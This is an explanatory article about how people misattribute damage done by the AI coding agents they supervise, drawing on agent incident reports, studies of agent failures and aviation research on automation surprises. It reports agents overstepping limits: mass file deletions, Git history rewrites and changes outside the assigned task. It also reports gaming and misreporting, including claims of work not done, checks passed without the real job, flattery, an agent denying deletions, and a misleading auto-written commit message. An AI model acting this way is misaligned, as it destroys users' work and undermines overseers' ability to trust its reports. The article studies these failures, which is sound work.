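# How people misdiagnose problems caused by the AI agents they supervise

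## What counts as misdiagnosing an agent's action

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as editing files or running commands, to carry out a task. The agent's supervisor is the person who gives it the task and is responsible for checking or correcting its work. Sometimes an agent's action does damage that the supervisor discovers only later and attributes to something else, such as an old fault in the files, their own mistake, or a software bug. That mistaken belief about the cause is a misdiagnosis. Attempts to explain it draw on aviation research, the psychology of blame, studies of what agents report about their own work, and accident analysis.

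An agent contains a language model, the kind of program that answers questions in a chat window. A model by itself only produces text, so ordinary software called the harness passes it instructions, runs the commands it writes and stores its memory. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, describes an agent as a loop that uses a model together with tools, memory and feedback from its surroundings. The AI company Anthropic describes Claude Code, its product for programmers, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it, although most people use "Claude Code" to mean both. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent gathers context, takes action and verifies the results for each task, while the person can "watch, redirect, or step away". A supervisor who steps away returns to the outcome and whatever message the agent has left, and has to reconstruct what happened in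 between.

### The deletion of 48,000 files

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a working project on a Windows computer in 103 seconds. The project was a set of programs for analysing historical stock-options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had asked the agent to copy the files it needed, make and test its repairs in the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten of the eleven repair jobs went without trouble. The last was to rebuild the test copy itself, called "the mirror".

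The mirror held 614 junctions. Microsoft's *Hard links and junctions* explains that a junction links one folder path to another folder. If C:\dira is a junction to C:\dirb\dirc, a program that opens C:\dira finds the contents of C:\dirb\dirc. Both paths lead to the same files, not to copies, and a junction looks like any other folder in an ordinary listing. The mirror's junctions led to the developer's live files.

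*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of what came next. The project already had a script for refreshing the mirror, but it could not do so in place, so the agent wrote a replacement that would first delete the old copy. Such a script deletes the files in a folder, then does the same in each subfolder. When it meets a junction, it should remove the link without touching the folder the link points to. The agent's script instead kept the junctions, followed them, and deleted the files in the folders they pointed to. The paths probably still began with the mirror's name, so even a supervisor who was reading along might not have noticed anything odd.

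The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and were supposed to be deleted. The developer assumed the remaining 48,218 were live.

The deletion also reached the developer's safety net. Git is a program that keeps a history of a project so that people can go back to earlier versions of its files. According to Git's documentation, it stores the contents of each file as a separate "object" with an ID of its own. A list called the index records the path of each file next to the ID of the object that holds its contents. Anyone who has the ID can recover the contents "as long as the object hasn't been deleted". Objects and index both sit in a hidden folder named .git, the index as a single file and the objects in a folder of their own. The objects went and the index survived. Git could therefore go on listing thousands of file names with nothing behind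 them, much as a library catalogue still lists books after someone has emptied the shelves. (Why the index escaped is less clear. Junctions can lead only to folders, never to single files, which may be the reason.)

All of this comes from the developer's own post, which TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* already described as deleted. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss. The mechanism is still plausible, since it requires only the ordinary behaviour of junctions and a script that doesn't account for them.

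After the script finished, the agent wrote, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something." The message came too late to save the files, but it spared the developer from guessing what had caused the loss.

### Had the agent said nothing

The rest of this story is hypothetical. Suppose the agent had reported only that it had rebuilt the mirror, and the developer had opened the project the next morning and found many folders empty.

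The obvious first move is to restore the files from Git, but Git lists their names and then fails to produce their contents. To a programmer, that looks like a damaged repository (the store in which Git keeps a project's history). Repositories can be damaged by ordinary causes such as a failing disk or a crash in the middle of a save, and the damage can go unnoticed for weeks because nobody needs the old files while the current ones are still there. So the developer might well conclude that the history was already damaged before the agent started work, and that the empty folders only revealed it.

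Or the developer might decide that it was their own mistake. Anyone who keeps a live project beside a near-identical copy can clear out the wrong one, and a vague memory of tidying something would be enough to convince them. The ten jobs that went well would have made this easier to believe, since the agent had left the originals alone each time.

A developer who investigated further would find the junctions intact and the folders behind them empty, and might conclude that Windows had failed. That guess is more plausible than it sounds, because junctions are one use of a wider Windows mechanism, which Microsoft's *Reparse Points and File Operations* cautions makes files behave in ways most Windows developers are not used to. An agent's own wording can also suggest a system failure. When Saw_Moe, a user of Google's coding agent Antigravity, lost a project's source code, the message about the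 loss attributed it to a deletion command that "went rogue" after running for more than 16 minutes. Somebody issued that command, but a reader of the message could easily conclude that the computer had malfunctioned.

A supervisor misdiagnoses an agent's action when the action caused a problem and the supervisor holds a false belief about what caused it. The supervisor can wrongly blame a pre-existing gap, their own error or a software fault. A supervisor who has not yet noticed the empty folders has not misdiagnosed anything, and neither has one who notices them and says "I don't know", which would have been the best answer available for the first hour. "The software failed" would have been the correct diagnosis if a bug in the harness had deleted the files without any command from the model.

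A supervisor may know that the agent deleted the files but wrongly believe that it disregarded the instruction to spare the originals. This case is harder to classify because the supervisor is mistaken only about how the deletion happened. It is still an error about the cause, but it is easier to correct because the natural next step is to read the agent's script, which shows what went wrong.

The other mistakes do more harm because they lead the developer to fix the wrong thing. A developer who thinks the files were already corrupted rebuilds the repository. One who blames their own slip resolves to be more careful, and one who blames Windows looks for an update. Then the agent gets the same job again, with the same kind of links in the mirror. Reading the script's log would have corrected any of these beliefs within minutes, and comparing the files with an earlier copy might have too, but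 a developer would do either only if they already suspected there was something to look up.

### Cause, enabling condition and responsibility

The real developer knew what had deleted the files, and the argument on Reddit was about the developer's lack of precautions. The post drew more than 1,400 comments in five days. According to 24 Канал's *Claude Code видалив 48 000 файлів користувача, а потім просто перепросив* (2026), most of them blamed the loss on neglect of basic precautions, above all the lack of an up-to-date copy on a remote service such as GitHub. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports the same criticism. InternetUA reports that a bot that summarises Reddit threads called the community's verdict unanimous and said people were harshly criticising the developer for not following basic practice. Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'*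 (2026) ran under the line "A classic case of FAFO, Reddit agrees", where FAFO is crude slang for recklessness that gets what it deserves.

None of these commenters misdiagnosed anything. They accepted that the agent's script had deleted the files. They criticized the developer for letting a deletion turn into a catastrophe, which is consistent with an accurate account of what the script did.

It helps to distinguish the triggering action from the enabling conditions, which let that action do harm. The triggering action was running the cleanup script. There were several enabling conditions. The mirror was full of links to live data, and the agent was free to run a script it had written on folders it should not have changed. Claude Code has a sandbox that restricts which files its commands can reach, but Antipov points out that it does not work on Windows without an added Linux layer called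 WSL2. There was also no current remote copy. The links and free access let the script reach the live files, whereas the lack of a copy only made the deletion permanent. The Reddit thread tended to blur this difference.

Responsibility is a separate judgement about who ought to have acted differently. The developer could have kept a remote copy, Anthropic could have made the sandbox work on plain Windows, and the agent could have checked for links before it ran a deletion script. People can agree on all these facts and still divide the blame differently.

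A smaller incident shows how much the three can differ. In buildersitch's *How I recovered code that Claude lost*, the agent had been rewriting a project's Git history and reported that only 7 saved versions remained where it had expected about 32. It had rewritten the backup branch as well. The agent named its own action as the cause: "I caused this by combining two filter-repo operations without verifying their interaction." The developer accepted that but still wrote of "a series of operator errors", having never pushed the code to GitHub and having told the agent to override the history. The instruction contributed in a different way from the missing backup, because in it the developer asked for the dangerous operation.

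Under the counterfactual test, a standard test of causation, something caused the damage if the damage would not have occurred without it. If the agent had not run its script, the 48,000 files would still have been there the next morning, so the agent caused the loss. The test also rules out the three misdiagnoses, which were an old corruption, a careless click and a Windows fault, because each implies that the damage would have occurred even with the agent switched off.

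But the missing backup passes the same test, because the developer could have restored nearly everything from a current remote copy. The junctions pass too, because without them the script would have deleted 7,332 files and stopped. The test can identify causes, but it can't rank them. The result also depends on which damage is being explained, since the missing backup was a cause of the permanent loss but not of the deletion.

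The test has a different problem when something else would have caused the same harm. Suppose the developer had planned to clear the mirror by hand that evening, with a script that handled links just as carelessly. The live files would have been deleted either way, so a literal reading of the test exonerates the agent, even though its script deleted them. The supervisor then has to work out what actually happened, step by step, from the trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, commands and results. A complete trace can show that the agent ran the script and that no remote copy existed, but it can't settle responsibility, which also depends on the standard of foresight expected of a developer or an agent.

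### Blaming an agent for what it did not do

A supervisor can't rerun past events without the agent. When damage keeps recurring, though, they can run a rough version of the counterfactual test by switching the agent off and waiting to see whether the damage continues. In March 2026, a developer failed to do this and made the reverse error of blaming an agent for damage it did not cause.

*Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo*, posted to the forum Hacker News by mthwsjc_ (2026), carried a complaint that Claude Code was running the command in the title every ten minutes. The command makes a project match its remote copy and throws away any changes to tracked files that the developer has not yet saved to Git. The evidence looked thorough, because the developer had checked the computer's running programs every tenth of a second and found no Git process around the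 time of a reset.

The cause was a tool that the developer had built and was running locally for testing. Once its settings pointed at the working folder, it reset that folder on every cycle, "destroying all uncommitted changes to tracked files", as the developer wrote in a correction on Hacker News. One commenter there noted scornfully that nobody had thought during the investigation to turn Claude off for ten minutes and see whether the problem stopped. This test would have taken very little effort because the resets came so regularly.

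Another Hacker News commenter also misdiagnosed the problem before the correction appeared. The commenter correctly established that Claude Code contains no code of its own that issues the reset command, but then guessed that the developer had most likely asked Claude to run it on a schedule. That guess attributed the resets to the model and its instructions, but neither was involved.

There is a tradeoff between misdiagnosis and the reverse error. A supervisor who suspects the agent whenever something breaks will seldom attribute a problem the agent caused to an old fault, but will quite often blame the agent for faults that were already there. Anyone evaluating a habit or tool meant to reduce one error therefore also has to check how much it increases the other.

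## What users report, and how often misdiagnosis may happen

The developer in the hypothetical version of the 48,000-file story could have blamed an old fault, their own mistake or Windows. In 2025 and 2026, users of real agents published accounts of blaming themselves or other software, then learning that an agent, or the program around it, had been involved. Nobody appears to have published a well-documented case of someone blaming an old fault in this way.

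### Users who blamed themselves

*claude code ate my repo*, by spikelab, gives the fullest account of self-blame. The programmer glanced at an editor and saw that Git no longer counted 876 files as part of the project. "My first thought was that I'd done something stupid," spikelab wrote, such as running a reset or deleting the folder where Git keeps its history. But the history and the files were still there.

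spikelab asked Claude to investigate. It found a commit (a saved version of the project) from 03:33 that morning which had dropped the files from Git's record. The commit came from a Claude Code session about an audio transcription tool, in which nobody had asked to remove anything. Ten sessions had been working on the project at once, and all of them shared one index, from which Git builds the next commit. In Claude's reconstruction, two sessions collided. One moved the index aside for an instant, and another found no index and created a new one that listed a single file.

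Whenever a session ended, a hook (a small script that spikelab had set up to run automatically) made a commit from the index. The index listed only one file, so Git recorded every other file in the previous version as deleted. Another hook had an AI write the commit message, which read "chore: remove archived logs and obsolete project files". Anyone skimming the history would have taken that for routine tidying.

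The self-blame didn't last, because the commit's timestamp led back to a session. spikelab was partly responsible, having written the hooks and chosen to run ten sessions on one index, but was wrong to blame a single careless command. The collision is still an inference from session transcripts, since spikelab doesn't describe reproducing it.

Self-blame can go on much longer when the user has nothing to check it against. In *Claude Code Felt Off for a Month. Here Is What Broke*, GDS K S describes spending about four weeks in March and April 2026 switching models and restarting the program, "convinced I had broken something in my own setup". On 23 April, Anthropic published a postmortem that named three bugs in its product. GDS K S was complaining about poor work, though, rather than damage from a particular action. *My AI coding assistant deleted my production model* (2026) is a founder's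 account of doubting their own memory for months while files disappeared, but in that case the agent had repeatedly denied deleting them.

### Users who blamed other software

The Eclectic Light Company's *Who called git, and how Claude was caught red-handed* (2026) describes two Mac users who got the same odd prompt to install Apple's developer tools so that the "git" command could run. Guy wondered whether a recent update to XProtect, Apple's malware protection, had caused it. Five days later, Greg suspected SilentKnight, a utility he had just updated. He consulted Claude, which explained how to extract the relevant part of the system log and then blamed SilentKnight too.

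SilentKnight's developer read the same extract and found the answer within minutes. The log listed the request's parent process, the program that had started it, only by its number, 14161. An entry less than six seconds earlier showed that 14161 was Claude's desktop app.

Guy and Greg both wrongly blamed a program that had recently changed. Guy's guess is the clearer example, since Claude's reading of the log may have strengthened Greg's. The only harm was an unwanted dialog box. The app called Git when it launched, without any decision by the model, so this isn't strictly a misdiagnosis of an agent's action. But it shows how easily a user can overlook an AI product running in the background.

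A more damaging case began on 28 March 2026 in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Two and a half hours into a session, unsaved changes to 45 files disappeared from the working folder. Razumovskiy, in *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD* (2026), found that something had run Git's stash command, which sets changes aside, and returned the files to their last committed state. Razumovskiy suspected checkpoints, Cursor's feature for undoing an agent's edits, but Cursor's staff replied that checkpoints don't use Git and that another internal operation was probably at fault.

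Even after that reply, Razumovskiy posted a new standing instruction for the agent that still attributed the stashes to checkpoints. The instruction was sensible anyway, because it told the agent to stop work whenever a stash existed, which would help no matter what had created the stash. So a fix based on a wrong diagnosis can still be useful, at least when it guards against the damage rather than its supposed source.

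The real source was still unknown when the discussion ended. According to a timeline that Cursor's own agent compiled and Razumovskiy supplied, the agent was only reading and searching files at the time, which suggests a harness fault.

### A gap that nobody blamed

The closest case to a user wrongly believing that a gap was already there is one where the user caught the problem first. In *What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files* (2026), the writer had asked an agent to clean up a folder of notes. The agent copied the bookmarks into a table of 723 rows and deleted 474 files. The writer counted the deletions, opened four files that the agent had kept, and compared about eight rows of the table with the original notes, and everything matched.

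Later that night, a separately written extraction found 196 web addresses that the first conversion had missed. The row check could not have found them, because the writer had picked rows from the new table and looked for their sources, and the missing bookmarks were never in the table. Checking all 723 rows instead of eight would not have found them either.

The writer never misdiagnosed anything. But if there had been no second extraction, and the writer had wanted one of those addresses a year later, they would naturally have concluded that they had never saved it. Few people would investigate further. Full cases of this kind may be so hard to find because people who think a thing was never there have no incident to write about.

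### An accusation that nobody resolved

In *Cursor deletes files and folders from my Mac* (July 2026), louisbrulenaudet reported that after they launched an agent, the editor's colour theme changed, a warning appeared about Apple's password store, and then the folders on the Mac disappeared. The same thing happened after a restart. The user erased the whole machine, reinstalled Cursor, and lost the files again. Ordinary work in another editor without Cursor's agents had caused no such problem.

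This is close to the test of switching the agent off, and it makes a coincidence or a failing disk look unlikely. But it doesn't show whether the cause was a command from the model, a bug in Cursor, or something harmful in the project files, which the user copied back each time. The user wrote in the title that an agent had issued no specific commands, but the discussion contains no trace that could confirm this. Cursor's staff asked whether the agent could run commands without approval and moved the conversation to email.

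Weeks later, in a reply to *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS*, the same user said they still had no solution and had cancelled their subscription. In that thread, another person had lost a folder's contents twice and asked whether macOS or an agent's cleanup command was responsible. In *Bug? that deleted all my files from macbook*, a user playing chess while an agent worked approved nearly ten requests for access to folders and apps, assuming that a new Cursor update had prompted them. The files then disappeared. Cursor's staff thought the agent might have been deleting them at that moment but couldn't confirm it. If the agent did delete them, this would be the most serious example of a user blaming the software for an agent's actions.

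### When "the software" is half right

Several of these users blamed software, which includes the harness. That answer is only partly right for the failures that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*. They define an agent-reactive bug as one that appears only when the model produces a particular response and the harness handles it badly.

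The researchers started with 32,373 public reports about two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. They excluded feature requests, faults that could not involve a model, and reports with little discussion. Two of the researchers sorted the remaining 3,037 reports by hand and classified 255 (8.4%) as agent-reactive.

One of them concerned a message that Gemini CLI was attaching to a commit. The model had put part of the message between backticks, the marks programmers use to set off code. The harness passed the message to Git through the shell, the program that runs typed commands. A shell treats text between backticks as a command to execute, so those words vanished from the message. A user who blames the harness is right that it should have protected the backticks. But the words would also have survived if the model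 had left the backticks out, so the harness's handling and the model's output both pass the counterfactual test. Blaming the harness becomes a misdiagnosis only if the user also concludes that the model's output played no part.

Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on "a handful of reports" that the model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the user had given Codex full access with no sandbox. The model tried to point HOME, the setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, then deleted the personal folder by mistake. A user who blames only a bug in Codex may leave full access on while waiting for an update.

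The harness also affects what the user sees. Chen and colleagues looked at cases where the model called a real tool but supplied a value that the harness could not handle. In LangChain, 11 of 12 such cases ended in a crash. In Gemini CLI, 13 of 29 led the agent to repeat the same failed step, and in CrewAI, 5 of 7 showed the user a raw error message. Similar model behaviour can therefore look like broken software in one product and an agent that keeps repeating a mistake in another.

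The most common symptom, seen in 108 of the 255 cases, was that the agent seemed to work normally but produced a wrong result without a warning. In one of these cases, Codex had edited several files when the harness replaced the conversation with a summary. The summary omitted the edits, so the agent drew up a new plan as if it had just begun. A user could easily mistake this for a fault in the model, but the harness had removed the information the model needed.

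Users and developers often disagreed about where to make repairs. In 114 of the 255 reports, a user had written a change to the harness, and in another 49 users complained about the harness. Users complained about the model alone in only 7 reports and about both in 5. In the other 80, they took no position. Developers accepted a change to the harness in 62 cases, attributed 39 to the model, joined the discussion without deciding where the fix belonged in 116, and did not respond in 38.

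These numbers are weak evidence about what users believe. An outsider can rewrite a harness whose code is public but can't retrain the model, so someone who thinks the model is at fault may still propose a harness fix. In 19 cases, users and developers openly disagreed, with users asking for a harness fix and developers pointing to the model. In one, Codex had overwritten a user's changes to a file, and the user suggested that the harness check whether a file had changed before editing it. An OpenAI developer replied that they had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level".

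### The MANDATE study

Case reports can show that misdiagnosis happens but not how common it is. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied agent failures on a larger scale in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They collected 163,487 posts by 82,951 people in eight Reddit communities from January 2025 to June 2026 and looked for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. They excluded general complaints, tasks that were too hard for the agent, and service problems such as outages.

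The researchers read 120 posts and drew up categories of failure from them, then used a language model to search larger samples for kinds of failure they had missed. This produced 23 categories in seven groups, which they named MANDATE after the groups' initials. A language model then classified the whole collection. On a test set of 95 posts, about 95% of its labels were correct, and it found about two thirds of the labels human readers had assigned. In the whole collection, it identified 6,623 separate failures in 4,367 posts.

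| Group | Categories | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 3 | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without making progress |
| Adherence failure | 4 | 26.8% | The agent ignores an explicit instruction |
| Misrepresentation | 4 | 17.3% | The agent reports work it did not do |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 6 | 15.7% | The agent changes things outside its task |
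| Social norm violation | 4 | 6.8% | The agent agrees with the user against the evidence |
| Exposure of information | 1 | 2.5% | The agent reveals private data |
| Deceptive optimization | 1 | 1.9% | The agent passes a check without doing the real job |

The 4,367 posts are 2.7% of the collection, but that isn't a failure rate, because people also post questions, news and promotion in these communities. The table's shares describe what people complain about. Complaints about adherence fell from 31% to 21% of the monthly total over the period, while complaints about termination and resources rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents got better at following instructions and that users responded by giving them longer tasks.

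In July and August 2026 they also surveyed 73 experienced users. Each participant first described, unprompted, a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 gave a specific incident that qualified, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. All participants then read short scenarios for five categories each and said whether they had experienced those failures. With this prompting, participants between them reported all 23 categories. The gap was starkest for excessive flattery and apology, which nobody had mentioned unprompted, although 13 of the 16 people who read a scenario about it said they had experienced it.

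The researchers compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was −0.06 between how often people recalled a failure unaided and how often they recognised it from a scenario, and 0.03 between the Reddit counts and the scenario answers. With only 23 categories and 14 to 17 raters for each, the study could have missed a modest relationship. Still, neither unaided recall nor a count of complaints seems to be a dependable guide to which failures happen most.

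Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. The correlation between the two ratings was −0.61, so people generally expected more serious failures to be harder to notice. Two examples were bypassing a security control and taking a consequential action without asking. Participants were judging short written scenarios, and nobody tested whether they would notice the failures in practice.

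People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than those who merely thought it plausible. Experience may teach people what to look for, but the difference may also arise because people can report a failure only if they noticed it and recognised it as the agent's. Someone who lost files to an agent and blamed the disk would have answered "no" and been counted among those without the experience. Only 5 of 17 participants said they had experienced an agent bypassing a security control, but Mittal and colleagues point out that such failures may happen out of the user's sight.

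The study compared the survey results with academic research and found that the failures participants saw most often tended to have the least developed research. Eleven of 17 participants had seen an agent keep running without making progress, a problem researchers haven't yet agreed on a name for. Only 1 of 14 had seen an agent expose private information, a problem that already has its own workshop and conference track.

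### Incidents that nobody files

People post about an agent failure only when they suspect the agent. A supervisor who blames the disk looks for help with disks, and one who blames their own careless click probably tells nobody. Even a large collection of reported agent failures would miss both incidents.

The researchers' filters can widen the gap. For *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues began with 6,051 closed bug reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI and kept 3,864. Along with duplicates and obsolete reports, they removed those that came from a user's misuse or faulty configuration. That makes sense in a study of engineering defects, but it would also have removed any report that everyone in the discussion wrongly blamed on the user. They traced 37.3% of the remaining bugs to errors in configuration or in connections between programs. They also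 note that users rarely report a model's ordinary mistakes as bugs. *When Agents Fail* (2026) covers a wider range of complaints because it draws on Stack Overflow and Hugging Face as well as GitHub, but it still depends on people connecting their trouble with an agent.

A made-up example shows how far this can distort a count. Suppose agents cause 1,000 damaging incidents and supervisors misdiagnose 300 of them, a true rate of 30%. Suppose also that one in five of those 300 supervisors later learns the truth, and that one in ten of everyone who knows the agent did it writes a post.

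| Invented example | Incidents | Posts about an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor correctly blames the agent | 700 | 70 |
| The supervisor misdiagnoses it, then learns the truth | 60 | 6 |
| The supervisor misdiagnoses it and never learns | 240 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 76 |

A researcher who read all 76 posts would find 6 stories of misdiagnosis and estimate a rate of 8%, about a quarter of the true rate. The researcher would miss the 240 supervisors who never learned the truth, whose misdiagnoses lasted longest.

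Posts could also overstate how often people misdiagnose incidents, because "I blamed myself, and it was the agent all along" makes a good story. If half of the 60 people who learned the truth wrote about it, they would account for 30 out of 100 posts, and the researcher would get the correct figure of 30% by luck. If all 60 did, the researcher would get 46%. The estimate is right only if supervisors who misdiagnose an incident are as likely to find out and post about it as supervisors who correctly blame the agent are to post. Nobody knows either probability. False accusations, like the one against Claude Code over the repeated Git resets, also add posts about incidents that agents didn't cause.

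None of these studies gives a rate of misdiagnosis. Mittal and colleagues recorded which failures people had encountered, and Chen and colleagues recorded where people wanted repairs, but neither group asked users what they had first thought the cause was. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to use traces to find damage that an agent demonstrably caused, then ask each supervisor what caused it before showing them the traces.

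## Two explanations from aviation: lapsed attention and a wrong picture of the machine

Nobody seems to have run such a study with AI agents, but researchers have spent decades investigating how airline pilots come to misunderstand their automation. A modern airliner can fly itself for most of a trip while two pilots supervise, and sometimes it does something neither of them expected. One explanation for their surprise is that they had stopped checking the automation closely because it usually worked. The other is that they had the wrong idea of how it behaved, so they misread what they saw even when they did check. In the case of the 48,000 deleted files, lapsed attention would mean that the developer never opened the script, while a wrong picture would mean that they read it but didn't realise it would follow the links.

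### Lapsed attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on people who work with automated systems and combines the findings in one model. The model covers complacency (checking a system too little because it has usually worked) and automation bias (relying on a machine's answer instead of looking for evidence).

In the model, a person comes to trust automation that works well and, since they normally have other work to do, gives that work more of their attention. They look at the automation less often, or look without taking in what they see. After a while they no longer quite know what it is doing. This has no consequences while the automation works, but when it fails they miss the signs.

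Each time someone skips a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping feels safer, so they skip more checks. This resembles what psychologists call learned carelessness. Noticing a failure has the opposite effect. According to *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), which compares this model with a rival, even one such failure can reduce trust considerably.

Complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention, and it doesn't imply laziness. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't remove it. Supervising an agent seems especially likely to produce it, because people hand over a task so they can do something else in the meantime. spikelab had ten sessions running at once, and one Cursor user approved nearly ten requests for access while playing chess.

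Checking less can even be the sensible choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking an agent's job properly takes a supervisor 6 minutes and always catches damage in time, while uncaught damage takes 20 hours to repair. If the agent does damage in one job out of 500, checking all 500 would take 50 hours and save 20 hours of repairs, so the supervisor should spend the time on other work.

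The trouble is that the supervisor doesn't know the true rate and has to guess it from experience:

| True rate of damage (invented) | Expected loss per unchecked job | Is a 6-minute check worth it? | Chance that 100 jobs in a row go well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 2.4 minutes | No | 82% |
| 1 in 200 | 6 minutes | Break-even | 61% |
| 1 in 100 | 12 minutes | Yes | 37% |

A supervisor might reasonably stop checking after 100 good jobs, even though an agent that does damage in one job out of 100 has more than a one-in-three chance of producing the same run and still needs checking. The run may also include silent defects, errors that no failed test, warning or crash reveals, which count as successes until somebody finds them. And the rate of damage can change with the job. The developer with the Windows project had seen ten repairs go well, none of which involved deleting a folder full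 of links.

The example also shows a difficulty with the model. Judging that somebody checked too little requires knowing how much checking would have been right, and Parasuraman and Manzey assume that some standard of optimal attention exists. In the first row of the table, a supervisor who never checks meets that standard, even on the day the agent deletes something, so the damage alone doesn't prove complacency. An investigator would have to know the odds and consequences as they stood beforehand, which hardly anyone does for an AI agent.

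The model explains why people miss failures, but it doesn't by itself explain why they later name the wrong cause. The signs that complacent supervisors miss are often the ones that would have identified the agent as the cause, such as a deletion command scrolling past. The trust that made checking seem unnecessary also makes them unlikely to suspect the agent afterward.

### A wrong picture of the machine

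Earl Wiener, who surveyed airline pilots in the 1980s, said the questions they asked most often about their automation were what it was doing, why it did that, and what it would do next. The second question is a request for a diagnosis. In his survey of Boeing 757 pilots, about 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still surprised them. About 20% said it had modes or features they still didn't understand.

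Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300 to learn what these surprises were. Pilots enter a route and target speeds and altitudes into the system, and choose modes that determine how it uses those targets. One mode might hold a fixed rate of climb, while another follows a whole programmed descent. Pilots could change altitude in at least five ways.

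They first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, asking for detailed accounts of surprises. Only 135 replied, so the answers illustrate the kinds of surprises pilots had but not how common they were. In 25 reports, pilots said they couldn't follow how the system worked out a descent. Another 28 concerned mode changes the pilot had not commanded.

One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control stopped them at 29,000 and they didn't update the figure in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft flew on, slowing from 280 knots to 190. The pilots eventually traced this to the old altitude. They knew which modes were engaged but had forgotten a number they had typed in much earlier.

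For the second study, Sarter sat in on 15 simulator sessions with ten crews who were learning to fly the aircraft. Their trouble with typing in data and finding pages mostly disappeared after the first three sessions, but they still had gaps in their understanding of how the parts of the system worked together. In an example of what psychologists call inert knowledge, a pilot might correctly describe what the automatic throttles do in a normal takeoff, then fail to apply this to a takeoff that had to be abandoned.

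In the third study, an experiment, 20 pilots flew a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, which the researchers had filled with situations that had caused trouble in the first two studies. Fourteen of the pilots had flown aircraft with this kind of automation for about 1,000 hours on average, and the other six were finishing their training. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but more than 14 made mistakes on each of seven other tasks.

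One question was how the pilots would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. At that speed, a pilot who pulls the throttles back must also disconnect the automatic throttles, which will otherwise push the power up again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the disconnection. One of the four who included it knew it only as a standard step and couldn't say what it was for.

Another was how to get out of the automatic landing approach if a controller suddenly ordered a turn. Three pilots knew all three ways to do it, three knew two, and seven knew none. The remaining seven mixed effective methods with ineffective ones, and might have tried the wrong ones first in a real emergency.

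We can't infer from these numbers how often pilots are confused on an ordinary flight, because Sarter and Woods were looking for problems, and several of the results record what pilots said in answer to questions rather than what they did. The results do show that competent people can use a machine every day with large gaps in their understanding of it. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots got by with a few familiar methods, so the gaps seldom mattered and pilots seldom discovered them.

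### Modes and weak feedback

A person makes a mode error by doing what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Typing a password with caps lock on is an everyday example. Sarter and Woods describe an aircraft whose pilots set either a rate of descent or an angle of descent through the same small display. A rate of 2,500 feet per minute and an angle of 2.5 degrees look almost identical there, and the mode determines which one the aircraft follows.

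Caps lock causes errors only when somebody types, but flight management systems could also change mode on their own, for example on reaching a target altitude. If a pilot set too steep a climb in one mode, the system switched to another to protect the aircraft's speed. All six pilots in training and five of the 14 experienced pilots couldn't say that this would happen.

A command can also change the mode indirectly. Before the 1990 crash at Bangalore, India, a pilot selected a lower altitude. Normally that would only have changed the target altitude, but because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, the selection started a descent with the engines idling. Sarter and Woods think the pilot didn't expect a mode change and so didn't look for one. The crew discovered the mode change ten seconds before impact.

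The information was in the cockpit, but pilots had to put it together from the name of the new mode on one screen, the target on another and perhaps a figure several pages deep in the computer. Some signs were also easy to miss. During the simulated flight, the researchers switched off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The system then removed some symbols from the main display, but it showed a warning flag only on a standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the main display.

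That last result fits either explanation. A supporter of Parasuraman and Manzey could call it a clear example of looking at a display without taking in what it shows, while Sarter and Woods blame the display for marking a failure with an empty space. Both are probably right, and a better display would have helped even an inattentive pilot.

### Reasoning backwards from a surprise

An automation surprise happens when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, and the operator notices only once the effects appear. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, argue that this is most likely when the system acts without an immediate command, the operator's mental model of how it behaves has gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing.

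They also found that crews usually detect the problem from the aircraft's behaviour. A mode display helps only a pilot who looks at it at the right moment and knows what the mode implies, and a pilot who expects no change has little reason to look. But every pilot knows roughly where the aircraft should be going, so they notice when it flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off.

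By then, the event that caused the surprise is over. The pilots have to infer the cause from the aircraft's behaviour, using the same mental model that failed to predict it. If that model doesn't include a rule for switching modes at 200 feet from a target, they can't arrive at that rule as the explanation. They will choose the best explanation the model does contain, which may be a broken instrument or a mistake of their own.

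Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested this kind of diagnosis directly in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*. They wrote descriptions of five events in which properly working automation had surprised a crew. They gave each pilot three of the descriptions and asked them to list as many possible explanations as they could. The researchers accepted an explanation if it named a correct cause, even if the pilot didn't say how that cause had produced the behaviour.

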